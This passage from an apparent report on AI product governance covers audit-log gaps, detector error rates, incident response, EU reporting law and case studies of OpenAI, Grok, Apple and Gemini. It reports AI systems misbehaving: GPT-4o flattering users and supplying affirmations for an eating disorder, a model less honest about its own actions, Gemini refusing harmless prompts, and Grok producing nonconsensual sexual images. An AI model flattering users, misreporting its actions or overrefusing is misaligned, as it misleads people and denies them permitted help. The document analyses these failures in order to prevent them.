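One of the 2025 reports was about a flaw in monitoring. Businesses that use Microsoft 365 rely on an audit log, a central record of who opened which file. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security training company Pistachio noticed that Copilot sometimes summarised a file without leaving an entry in the log. He found the flaw by accident while trying to produce log entries to test a feature for Pistachio.

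Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* gives Korman's account of what followed. Microsoft changed Copilot's behaviour within a week, while the report's official status still showed that staff were trying to reproduce the fault. In August it scheduled the full fix for the 17th, allowed Korman to publish from the 18th, and told Korman that it did not plan to inform customers. Microsoft said it would not issue a public identifier for the flaw because the fix would install itself, so customers had nothing to do. Korman objected that some customers keep these records to comply with medical privacy law, and that their existing logs would still be wrong. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* records the same rating ("important"), the same date for the fix and the reported decision not to notify customers.

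Microsoft's 2026 report describes what is evidently the same fault, though it does not name the researchers. A second logging system had captured the missing activity, and investigators used it to analyse over 90 million security logs. They found no evidence of harm to customers and no confirmed exploitation. Microsoft now uses the second system to search for threats more quickly.

The two accounts are compatible. The second log was a very good precaution, because Microsoft could not have investigated at all without it. But Korman's objection is also sound, since a customer who has to prove who read a patient's file needs to know that the record is incomplete, even if no attacker exploited the gaps. Korman also learned that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had found and reported the problem a year earlier. If so, Microsoft already had the information and failed to act on it,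 and more monitoring would not have fixed that.

A log can fail silently in other ways. Knowles (2026) reports in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* that Microsoft's tool for building AI agents did not log certain administrative actions from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025. The unlogged actions included changes to an agent's authentication and to logging itself. A simple protection is to have software perform a few known actions every day and raise an alarm if they don't appear in the log.

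### Why most alarms are false

Automated detectors have a different weakness, which is that when harm is rare, most of the conversations they flag can be harmless. If 10,000 of 100 million conversations are harmful, a detector that catches 90 per cent of them will flag 9,000. If it also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other 99,990,000, it will produce 99,990 false alarms. Only about 8 per cent of the 108,990 flagged conversations would then be harmful.

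The detector is still valuable, because a flagged conversation is over 800 times as likely to be harmful as one picked at random. But if the 100 million conversations took place in one day and each flagged one took two minutes to read, the company would need about 600 people reading for six hours each to get through them all. To reduce the reading, it could make the detector stricter or send everything it flags to a second, slower detector. In the last row below, the second detector catches 90 per cent of the harmful conversations it receives and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest.

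| Arrangement | Harmful conversations flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | Harmful conversations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 9,000 | 99,990 | 8% | 1,000 |
| Stricter detector (catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.01%) | 6,000 | 9,999 | 38% | 4,000 |
| Original followed by a second detector | 8,100 | 5,000 | 62% | 1,900 |

The second detector looks like the most efficient option and would require about 73 readers. This calculation assumes that the two detectors make different mistakes. If both flag crime fiction as a threat, the second will confirm many of the first one's errors.

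How accurate a flag must be depends on what the company does in response. If a helpline number reaches one person who needs it, showing it to eleven others who don't does little harm, but closing accounts or calling the police on the same evidence would be indefensible.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

False alarms also distort estimates of how common a problem is. In the example above, a company that simply counted flags would report nearly eleven times as many harmful conversations as there were. This matters for the best-known figures of this kind, which OpenAI published in October 2025 in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted them into numbers of people, assuming roughly 800 million weekly users.

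| Sign in the conversation | Share of users in a week | Share of messages | People a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts) | 1.2 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like, had outside experts in mental health and safety review the definitions, and used them to estimate the rates in real traffic. It calls the results its best current estimates and warns that they may change significantly, because small differences in measurement have a large effect on the estimated rates of such rare events. The categories overlap, so their rates can't be added to get a total.

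OpenAI acknowledges the problem of false alarms and compares it to testing for a rare disease, but does not publish its detectors' error rates. Rearranging the earlier formula for AI judges gives a true rate of (*m* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*), where *m* is the measured rate, *t* the share of real cases a detector catches and *f* the share of other users it wrongly flags. Suppose that 0.15 per cent is simply the share of users flagged and the detector catches 90 per cent of real cases. With no false alarms, the true rate would be 0.17 per cent, or about 1.3 million people. With false alarms for one user in a thousand, it would be 0.06 per cent, or about 440,000, which is still enough people to justify a great deal of work. OpenAI may already have corrected its figure for such errors.

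The figures count people who show signs of distress while using ChatGPT, but don't show that ChatGPT caused it. Many would have been just as distressed without it, and some may have found help sooner because of it. Judging the product requires knowing how it replied. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5, then its default model, had reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65 per cent in conversations about severe mental illness and about suicide, and by about 80 per cent in those involving emotional reliance. It did not give the rates of such replies in real traffic before and after the update. If 20 per cent had been poor, a 65 per cent reduction would leave 7 per cent. That would be 84,000 poor replies a week if each of the 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning received one reply. If 2 per cent had been poor, it would be 8,400.

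Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found smaller improvements, of 39 to 52 per cent, on conversations chosen to be difficult. They agreed with one another in 71 to 77 per cent of cases, so there is no undisputed standard for judging a detector. OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models, which may be the most useful result for later launches.

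OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) reports that the company had also trained ChatGPT to connect warning signs within a conversation and across separate ones. In OpenAI's own difficult tests, safe replies improved by 50 per cent in long conversations about suicide and self-harm and by 16 per cent where the danger was to someone else. The tests imitate high-risk situations, so these percentages cannot be compared with the 2025 estimates for real traffic. The publication contains no new estimates of how many users are affected.

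### Slow harms and the price of watching

To connect separate conversations, OpenAI has a model write *safety summaries*, short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. If somebody described despair on Monday and asked an ordinary question about medicine on Thursday, a detector that reads one conversation at a time would not flag the second. ChatGPT uses the summaries only when they bear on a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time.

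The notes also create a sensitive record about people who did not ask for one. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some evidently contain mistakes. A false note that a user has threatened someone could affect every reply until the note expires. The invented chatbot's memory had the same weakness, but its users could at least read and delete their notes.

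Dependence is harder to detect than danger because each conversation may be pleasant and harmless. It shows up in how a person's use changes over time. Someone may talk to the chatbot for ten minutes a day in January and four hours a day in June, mostly at night, and stop mentioning friends. A company can detect such a change in usage data but can't determine the cause from it. The chatbot may have made the person lonely, or the person may have turned to it after a bereavement.

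A company could learn more by keeping a random group of users without the new feature for several months and then surveying both groups. Suppose 10,000 people in each group answer, and 6 per cent of those with the feature have largely stopped seeing friends, compared with 5 per cent of the others. Chance would rarely produce a difference that large in groups of this size, but it easily could with 1,000 people in each. If the difference held for all 100 million users, it would amount to a million people. The method is slow, and the loneliest users may not answer surveys, but it is one of the few that can separate the product's effects from problems users already had.

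All of this requires a company to examine what people tell it in confidence. Microsoft limited the intrusion when it analysed 37.5 million Copilot conversations from 2025. Software removed personal details and sorted the conversations by topic, and no researcher read them. This method suits a study of how habits vary by device and time of day, but it is less suited to finding new harms, because the software can only sort conversations into categories that someone has thought of. Removing people's identities also makes it harder to follow one person over several months, which is how a company would detect dependence.

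Where people do read conversations, the company can show them only those that a user reported or a detector flagged, plus a small sample, and record who opened each one. Deleting conversations after thirty days also protects users from leaks and curious employees. But at the invented company, it would have erased the conversations in which the chatbot first recorded a user's suspicion before the company discovered the fault in the seventh week. A reasonable compromise is to delete most conversations quickly and ask some users for permission to keep theirs longer.

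### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act will require some companies to monitor products after release, but most ordinary consumer chatbots fall outside its main monitoring rules, which cover only *high-risk* systems. These are either systems for uses listed in the law's Annex III, such as recruitment or emotion recognition, or AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. A general assistant that helps with recipes and homework normally falls into neither group, but a health assistant might be high-risk if it counts as a medical device.

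Providers of high-risk systems must monitor them under a written plan, which is part of the product's technical documentation. They must also report serious incidents. According to Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents*, an unofficial copy of the law with its definitions, these include serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The definition is broad because it covers harm that the system leads to "directly or indirectly", a phrase the European Commission (2025) quotes in draft guidance.

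The deadlines run from the day the company becomes aware of the incident, according to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, which gives the law as amended in July 2026:

- two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for other serious incidents.

These are the latest permitted deadlines. A company must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and it can send an incomplete report first. If another law already imposes equivalent reporting, or the system is a medical device, the AI Act requires the company to report only breaches of fundamental rights.

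The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), whose text appears in *AI Act Documents*, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It did not postpone the separate chapter that contains the articles on monitoring and incident reports. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. But those articles bind only providers of high-risk systems, so they probably have no practical effect until the later dates. Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, so a company that replaces its model every few months may soon lose the exemption.

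National authorities handle most high-risk systems, but the AI Office, part of the European Commission, generally supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and those that form part of a very large platform or search engine. Under the amendment, providers of high-risk systems in these groups, including those at large internet companies, will report to the AI Office. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for the monitoring plan. Its guidance on reporting incidents was still a draft when Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, listed it after the amendment.

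A separate duty matters more for chatbots at present. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, must report serious incidents to the AI Office whether or not anyone uses the model in a high-risk system. This duty has applied since August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. The duty covers only the model's developer, so a company that builds a companion chatbot on someone else's model may not have to report incidents itself.

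None of these deadlines fits dependence well, because a teenager's gradual withdrawal from friends has no clear date, as a death does, and a company can delay becoming aware of it by never measuring it. For incidents that do have a date, the law bars a provider of a high-risk system from investigating by altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes before it has informed the authorities. Engineers who want to repair a fault the same night therefore need to keep an exact copy of the version that failed.

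## Correcting a product that causes harm

A company usually learns that its product is causing harm before anyone knows why. Staff have to limit the damage before they have all the facts, then repair the product without adding a new fault. A workable procedure has nine steps: confirm the report, grade its severity, name an owner, contain the harm, find the cause, repair the product, tell the people affected, review the product again before restoring it, and change the release criteria. The order of the first few steps can change. For example, if a chatbot is reported to be sending children sexual messages, the company should switch it off rather than leave it running for a day while staff confirm the report.

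### From the first complaint to the restored product

Suppose a man complains that a chatbot has replied for weeks as if his wife were plotting against him. An engineer first saves the exact version of the software, the chatbot's notes about him and the logs, then tries to reproduce the fault. A few normal replies don't rule it out. If the fault appears in one reply in fifty, ten attempts will miss it 82 per cent of the time, and the engineer needs about 150 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Each attempt also has to start from the saved notes, because a new account has no record of suspicion for the chatbot to build on.

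Severity depends on how bad the harm is, how many people it may reach, whether it is still happening and whether the company can undo it. Staff should base the grade on the worst plausible reading of the evidence, not just on confirmed cases. If one affected user in a hundred complains, twelve complaints probably mean that about 1,200 people were affected. The invented company might act within an hour on a danger to someone's life, within a day on false suspicions, and in the next release on a note that names the wrong football team. Because a lower grade suits almost everyone involved, lowering one should require a second person's agreement.

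One named person then runs the response. That person should not be the engineer who wrote the faulty change, and needs the authority to switch the feature off without asking the vice-president whose growth figures would suffer. A *playbook*, a written plan for one kind of incident, can set out these arrangements in advance. Microsoft formalised playbooks on 13 topics in 2025 so that its security response centre, product groups and lawyers follow the same process for AI incidents. Staff rehearse them in readiness drills and in tabletop exercises, where they talk through an imaginary incident. Microsoft does not list the topics or report what the drills revealed. The most useful drill may be to time engineers rolling a product back on a Saturday night, because this could reveal problems that are not obvious from the written plan, such as a step that needs an absent colleague's password.

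Once the owner has contained the harm, engineers look for its cause. A model update often combines several training changes that seem harmless individually. Five changes have 32 possible combinations (2^5), and retraining a large model for each would cost too much, so engineers usually test the few most likely ones and accept some uncertainty. They also have to find out why the fault got through review. The chatbot's fault got through because no test ran longer than one conversation.

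To repair the product, engineers change the software so that it writes "the user suspects his wife" instead of "his wife is plotting against him", and they correct the existing notes. They should also test the new version in other languages and on suspicions about employers and neighbours.

The company also tells affected users what happened, what it has changed and what they can do, such as deleting their notes. This message can itself cause harm if someone else reads it. For example, a man's wife may be the first to see a notice on the family tablet about his distrust of her, so the company should show the details only after he signs in.

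The repaired feature then goes back to the reviewing body, because engineers who have spent all week on a repair want to believe it works. If the fault occurred in one conversation in 1,000, a clean test of 1,000 conversations would be weak evidence that the repair worked. By the rule of three, the reviewers again need about 3,000. Finally, they make the longer test a criterion for every product with a memory and run it on those already released.

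### Choosing how to contain the harm

The owner can choose from several actions, and the quickest is rarely the most complete. The times below are rough and assume that the company prepared in advance.

| Action | Speed | Side effects | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the chatbot's instructions | Minutes to hours | Replies on unrelated subjects may change, and persistent users can get around the new wording | Easy |
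| Add a filter | Hours to days | It blocks some harmless requests | Easy |
| Limit some users, for example by age or country | Hours | Harm continues among the others, and innocent users lose access | Easy |
| Roll back to an earlier version | Hours to a day | Users lose unrelated improvements, and old faults may return | Easy if the newer version still exists |
| Switch off the feature | Minutes | Everyone who relied on it loses it | Easy at first, harder once users have moved on |
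| Withdraw the product | Minutes if abrupt, weeks with proper notice | Users may lose saved work, habits or a source of comfort | Hard |

The last column covers only the action itself. None of these measures can undo harm that has already happened, such as strangers copying a photograph or someone becoming ill after following bad medical advice.

Combining a fast, partial measure with a slow, complete one often works best. If a fault harms 1,000 people a day, a rollback that takes 24 hours lets it harm 1,000 more. If engineers also change the instructions after two hours, and the change prevents 60 per cent of the harm from then on, the total falls to about 450. The danger is that the owner cancels the rollback because the partial measure makes the problem look solved.

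### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

OpenAI used this combination in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it excessively agreeable. OpenAI gave the following dates:

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began giving users the update |
| Friday 25 April | It completed the release |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Staff watched early use and feedback. By Sunday they could see that the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night they changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation |
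| Monday 28 April | OpenAI began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | It published its second, longer explanation |

The fault came from training, in which software scores a model's answers using several *reward signals* and adjusts the model to produce higher-scoring answers more often. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour answers that agree with the user. This and other changes had each looked beneficial on their own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had limited flattery.

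OpenAI launched the update despite some expert testers' unease because the prepared tests and user trials looked good. Some testers were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged flattery. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of flattery for some time, but its review did not require anyone to check for it. The tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with malicious users, and the company's research on emotional reliance had not become part of the launch process.

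Users noticed the fault during ordinary conversations and complained. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, citing Bloomberg, reports that one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which it supplied.

OpenAI's staff acted quickly once they had recognised the problem. The company handled the release less well, because it expanded the update from the first users to all of them in about a day. Holding it at one per cent of users over the weekend would have kept it from nearly everyone else.

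In its first explanation, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised more tests, more trials with users before release, and a choice of personalities. Willison, a software developer, called that post "relatively thin" and welcomed the second one, in which OpenAI described the combination of training changes and admitted that launching had been "the wrong call". OpenAI also reported in the second post that ChatGPT's memory had made the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

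In the second account, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and user trials looked good. It also promised to test for flattery before each launch, give more weight to expert testers, sometimes run an additional trial with volunteers, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

OpenAI has kept at least some of these promises. It released GPT-5 in August 2025 with several preset personalities, and reported that flattering replies had fallen from 14.5 per cent to under 6 per cent on prompts designed to elicit them. It added emotional reliance to its standard tests that October. Stronger evidence came in 2026, when it cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model was less honest with users about its actions. It is still hard to tell whether testers' unease would be enough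 to stop a launch without measurements, since OpenAI had test results for Astra.

### Grok and photographs of real people

The Grok case went much worse. Grok is the chatbot of xAI, which owned the social network X at the time and has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence, a subsidiary of SpaceX. On X, a user can reply to someone's photograph and publicly ask Grok to alter it. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, point out that people who wanted to make and spread a fake intimate image used to have to find a tool, upload a picture, generate the fake in private and then publish it elsewhere. Grok let them do all of this with a single public request.

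Lawsuits by Virginia and Oregon allege weak safeguards at launch. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports Virginia's allegation that Grok's published instructions told it to "assume good intent", stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean a minor, and placed few restrictions on sexual content. Virginia also argues that most large developers had designed their products to prevent users from making sexualised images, while xAI advertised a "spicy mode". According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. These remain allegations, but they concern the kind of choices that a launch review is meant to question.

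Most of the dates below come from the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) and from Ofcom (2026), the UK's online safety regulator.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | Users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs |
| 31 December | Elon Musk, who controls the company, shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and requests surged |
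| 5 January 2026 | Ofcom contacted X and set a deadline of 9 January for an explanation |
| 8 January | X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users |
| 12 January | Ofcom opened a formal investigation |
| 14 January | X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for any user |

Between 31 December and 8 January, Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. Several groups have estimated how many were sexual. *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud's report for the research group AI Forensics, covers the beginning of the surge. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find images of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, extrapolated from a random sample to 4.6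 million images, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

| Estimate | Material | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 20,000 images, 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images, 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 images, 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65%, or 3 million |
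| Fontana and colleagues | 50,041 conversations in which Grok made an image, 19 February to 27 March | Explicit requests for intimate images of real people that Grok fulfilled | About 3% |

The first three estimates do not establish how many people had consented, and the centre counted anyone in swimwear or underwear. The centre extrapolated its figure of 23,000 sexualised images of children, which Vergnolle also uses, from 101 images in the sample. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and some of the images may not meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. Even the lowest estimate for the surge works out at 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. Switching off edits of real people on 1 January, while engineers built a filter, would have prevented most of these images.

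X's first restriction reduced the number of images considerably, but paying users could continue generating them. Virginia argues that the restriction "simply made that generation profitable". Payment makes users easier to identify, which may have deterred some of them, but requiring it is a poor way to contain abuse because it doesn't distinguish abusers from other users.

The restriction of 14 January had two parts, which news reports sometimes treated as one. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, Grok's account on X would refuse in every country to edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Grok would also refuse to generate images of real people in such clothing, but only where those images are illegal. The next day, the Washington Times (2026) cited multiple reports that people could still make the edits. A week later, Conger and colleagues found that Grok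 largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website.

On 15 January, 29 of the 101 sexualised images of children in the centre's sample were still public, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. Stopping new images does not help a child whose altered photograph is already circulating, so removing existing images needs its own deadline and a person or team responsible for it.

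Fontana and colleagues found that the abuse continued for weeks after the fix. A language model flagged 2,643 conversations, and a person who read them all confirmed 1,526. Their 3 per cent estimate is not comparable with the January estimates because they used a much narrower definition, but it does show that X had not solved the problem. Only 5 per cent of the confirmed cases involved replacing clothes with swimwear, while 60 per cent involved making clothing more revealing in some way. Users also asked for transparent fabric, wet skin or a different pose. Many of these requests look harmless on their own, so a filter has to check the photograph, the earlier messages and the finished image together.

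The study also suggests a quicker measure, which was to suspend the most active accounts. Of the 839 users responsible, 170 repeat requesters accounted for 56 per cent of the cases, and the nine most active for a fifth. Suspending those nine accounts would not have prevented most of the abuse, and their owners could have opened new ones, but it would have taken X very little time.

In June 2026, reporters for Wired found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to getting around Grok's restrictions were publicly available. By then, SpaceX had estimated its legal risks from Grok at more than €460 million.

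### How X, xAI and the regulators responded

When journalists first asked about the images, they received only the reply "legacy media lies" (Associated Press, *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images*, 2026). Musk said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it (Lhomedet and Tabahriti, *Factbox*, 2026). X said it removed illegal material, suspended accounts and worked with the authorities.

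The company has kept to this position. In its reply to the state lawsuits, it called such images "abhorrent" and said it had promptly tightened protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. It has also sued a user in South Carolina, whom it accuses of making child sexual abuse material with Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). The users who asked for these images deserve much of the blame, but a lawsuit months later does not contain an incident. The company can act much faster by blocking requests before Grok fulfils them. Calling its response prompt is also generous, since more than a week passed between the surge and the first restriction.

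X may have had trouble recognising the surge as a problem because its usage figures looked excellent. On 6 January, its head of product announced that four days of heavy traffic had brought the highest engagement in X's history, but did not mention the images. An incident owner should not treat rising use as evidence that a product is safe.

Malaysia and Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok, and California opened an investigation on 14 January. Most of the later cases remain undecided:

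- In the UK, Ofcom called the January fix "a welcome development" but continued its investigation. In Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), which it updated on 14 October, the regulator narrowed the case to illegal content. It had not issued a provisional finding. Among other things, the law requires X to update its risk assessment before it makes a significant change to its service. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.
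- In the EU, the European Commission opened a formal investigation of X in early 2026 and had not reached a decision by 3 December. A separate EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect that week. Vergnolle questions whether new rules will help if regulators do not vigorously enforce the ones they have.
- In the United States, Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November under consumer protection laws. Virginia alleges that X's statements about the January fix misled the public, and wants $2,500 for each wilful violation.

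Virginia's claim gives companies a practical reason to describe a repair precisely. It would have been embarrassing to announce that Grok's account on X now refused these edits while the app and website did not, but people would have known where they were still at risk.

### Repairs that are too narrow or too broad

Engineers under pressure tend to fix only the example reported in the news. X's rule named bikinis, but Grok continued to produce images of people in leotards. Reviewers can guard against this by writing their own variations of the reported case and keeping them from the engineers until the repair is ready. They should also test everywhere users can reach the same model, which in Grok's case included the app and the website.

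Apple's first response to a similar problem was narrower still. Its iPhones used AI to condense notifications, and in December 2024 the BBC complained about a false summary shown under its name. The summary said that the man accused of killing an American insurance executive had shot himself. In early January 2025, after further errors, Apple said it would label the summaries more clearly. A label leaves the false headline in place and relies on readers to doubt it. On 16 January, Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version of its software, and the change reached the public later that month. Apple brought these summaries back later in 2025 as an option, with a warning that they might change a headline's meaning. The suspension was a better remedy than the label because it removed the errors where they did most harm and left other summaries alone.

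A correction can also go too far. Google had tuned its Gemini chatbot to show a range of people, partly because image generators tend to draw everyone alike. In February 2024, users found that it did this in historical images too, drawing German soldiers of 1943 as Black and Asian. Google explained that it had not allowed for requests where showing a range of people made no sense, and that the model had also become so cautious that it refused some harmless prompts. The aim was reasonable, but Google needed to test the correction on requests it should not have affected.

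Google paused the generation of all images of people on 22 February. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, hoped to restore the feature within a few weeks, but it took until late August. Google restored it first for paying users in English and did not allow photorealistic images of identifiable people or of children. Six months was a long time to withhold a popular feature, but few users suffered much, and restoring it early with the same fault would have been harder to excuse.

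### Restoring and withdrawing too quickly

A company can turn a feature back on by changing a setting, without a new review, so the review required before launch has to apply to restored features too. Engineers may have found only one of several causes of the harm, and the company may have changed the model again while the feature was off, which makes the old test results unreliable. The temptation to skip the review is greatest when engineers have found a plausible cause and users are asking for the feature every day.

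Rolling back a product restores a version that passed its review under earlier criteria. When OpenAI went back to the previous GPT-4o, it described the model's replies as more balanced, but its launch process had never included a test for flattery. The old version was clearly better than the new one, but OpenAI should have tested whether it was good enough as soon as it had the means. Rolling back first was still right, since waiting for that test would have left users with the worse model.

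Abrupt withdrawal can hurt the people a company means to protect. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Some users had built their work around the older model, and others described the change as the loss of a friend. OpenAI returned it to paying subscribers within days. Clinicians later found that GPT-4o gave inadequate replies to people in distress more often than an updated GPT-5 did, so the users most attached to the old model may have been among those it served worst. A gradual withdrawal might have avoided the distress and the hurried restoration. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice when it finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

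For a companion chatbot, the company could first stop accepting new users, then tell existing users when the old version will end and let them save their conversations. It should also test how the replacement responds to someone who is grieving for the old version. If the chatbot seriously endangers children, there is no time for this, and a sudden suspension, like Meta's withdrawal of AI characters from teenagers, may be better. The app should still give teenagers an explanation and a way to reach a person, because some of them will have told the character things they had told nobody else.

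## Checking whether the review system works

A company learns much more about its review system when a fault gets through and causes an incident than when a feature causes no trouble, because a trouble-free feature may have had a fault that reviewers removed or no fault at all. Judging the system therefore takes several indirect measures, and someone who gains nothing from good results has to check them.

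### Seven measures

Directors can learn most of what they need from seven measures. A company with good launch records can calculate all of them, but each can be misleading or manipulated by staff.

| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share reviewed | Launches with a decision on record before the first user, divided by all launches in the release software | The company can count an instant answer to a questionnaire as a review |
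| Refusals and conditions | Share of decisions that stop or change a launch | Reviewers can add conditions that the team already planned to meet |
| Overrides | Launches that managers approved against the reviewers' advice, divided by all advice to refuse or delay | Managers can persuade reviewers to change their advice first |
| Missed failures | Faults found after release that the review should have caught, per 100 launches | Weak monitoring finds few faults |
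| Median delay | Middle value of the working days between a complete file and a decision | Reviewers can keep calling the file incomplete |
| Time to correction | Days from the first complaint or alarm to a tested repair | Staff can start the clock only when they confirm the report |
| Repeat incidents | Incidents with a cause that the company had already repaired, in any product | Staff can describe an old cause in new words |

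An override rate can look harmless or serious depending on the denominator. If reviewers object six times in a year of 450 reviews and managers override three of those objections, the rate is 0.7 per cent of reviews but 50 per cent of objections.

A median also hides the worst cases. If 90 launches wait two working days and ten wait 60, the median delay is two days, even though a tenth of the teams lost almost three months. The company should also report the longest waits, and report deep and light reviews separately, because there are so many light reviews that they determine the overall median.

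Time to correction depends most on the starting date. Microsoft scheduled the full repair of Copilot's audit log for 44 days after Zack Korman noticed the gap in July 2025. Another researcher had reportedly flagged the gap the year before, and the repair took more than a year from that report.

Of the seven measures, missed failures come closest to what the company wants to know, but it can count only those that somebody has found. It can estimate the rest by comparing the failures it found with those outsiders found. Suppose the company's monitoring found 40 missed failures last year, outsiders found 30, and 12 appear on both lists. Monitoring found 12 of the outsiders' 30, or 40 per cent. If it also found 40 per cent of all missed failures, there were about 100. The two lists together contain 58, so about 42 remain unknown. This method assumes that the two groups search independently, but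 in practice both tend to notice conspicuous failures, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

Any of these measures becomes less reliable once someone's bonus depends on it. A head of review who is paid to reduce delay can reduce it by reading less. It helps to pair measures where improving one tends to worsen the other, such as delay and missed failures, and make the same person responsible for both. Someone else should decide what counts as a missed failure.

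### What a low refusal rate can mean

Refusals attract the most attention and are probably the hardest of these figures to interpret. In this invented example, two divisions of a company each refuse 1 per cent of launches:

| | Division A | Division B |
|---|---|---|
| Launches decided | 500 | 500 |
| Refused | 5 | 5 |
| Teams that consulted reviewers during design | 410 | 40 |
| Proposals dropped or redesigned before the formal review | 90 | 3 |
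| Approved with a condition that changed the product | 220 | 15 |
| Median time a reviewer spent on a file | 9 hours | 25 minutes |
| Missed failures in the following year | 4 | 31 |

Reviewers in Division A influence products early, so few bad proposals reach a formal decision, while reviewers in Division B approve nearly everything after a brief look. The first two rows alone don't show this difference.

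The last row doesn't prove that Division A's reviewers are better, because Division B may build riskier products or monitor them more closely. To compare the reviewers directly, the company could have both groups assess the same 30 files without seeing each other's decisions. A high refusal rate is also ambiguous, because it may come from strict reviewers or from product teams that don't know the criteria.

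### What Microsoft, Google and Meta publish

Microsoft and Meta publish how many reviews they conduct, but not how many launches they had, so an outsider can't calculate the share reviewed. Microsoft gives no figures for refusals, overrides, delays or correction times in its 2026 report's chapter on developing, releasing and operating AI, and Meta gives none in its account of its privacy programme. Google describes its launch reviews and forums in its 2026 report but doesn't say how many launches it reviewed, refused, delayed or corrected.

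The companies instead publish many figures about effort, but a company with a poor review process could report similar ones. Microsoft reports that 99 per cent of its employees completed a conduct course that prominently covered responsible AI, and that its AI Red Team did one and a half times as much testing as the year before. Meta has paid more than $25 million over 15 years to over 1,400 outside researchers who reported faults, an average of about $18,000 each.

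Microsoft comes closest to reporting the failures that reviews missed. It reported more than 600 AI safety and security cases from 2025, but doesn't say how many involved products that had passed a review, or how many its reviewers should have prevented. It also says it can now respond to incidents faster, but doesn't give response times from before or after the change. The company probably has at least some of this information, since its internal tools show managers test results, incident data and compliance.

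Companies have legitimate reasons to keep figures on refusals and overrides private. Newspapers would misread a refusal rate, and reviewers might stop putting objections in writing if the company published how often it overrode them. Publishing definitions with the figures would reduce the first problem, and an outside auditor who read the underlying files could partly address the second.

Comparing companies would also require shared definitions, which the G7 countries' voluntary reporting scheme for AI developers could supply. According to Microsoft, more than 50 organisations have promised to report under the scheme's second version, released in May 2026.

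### Internal audit

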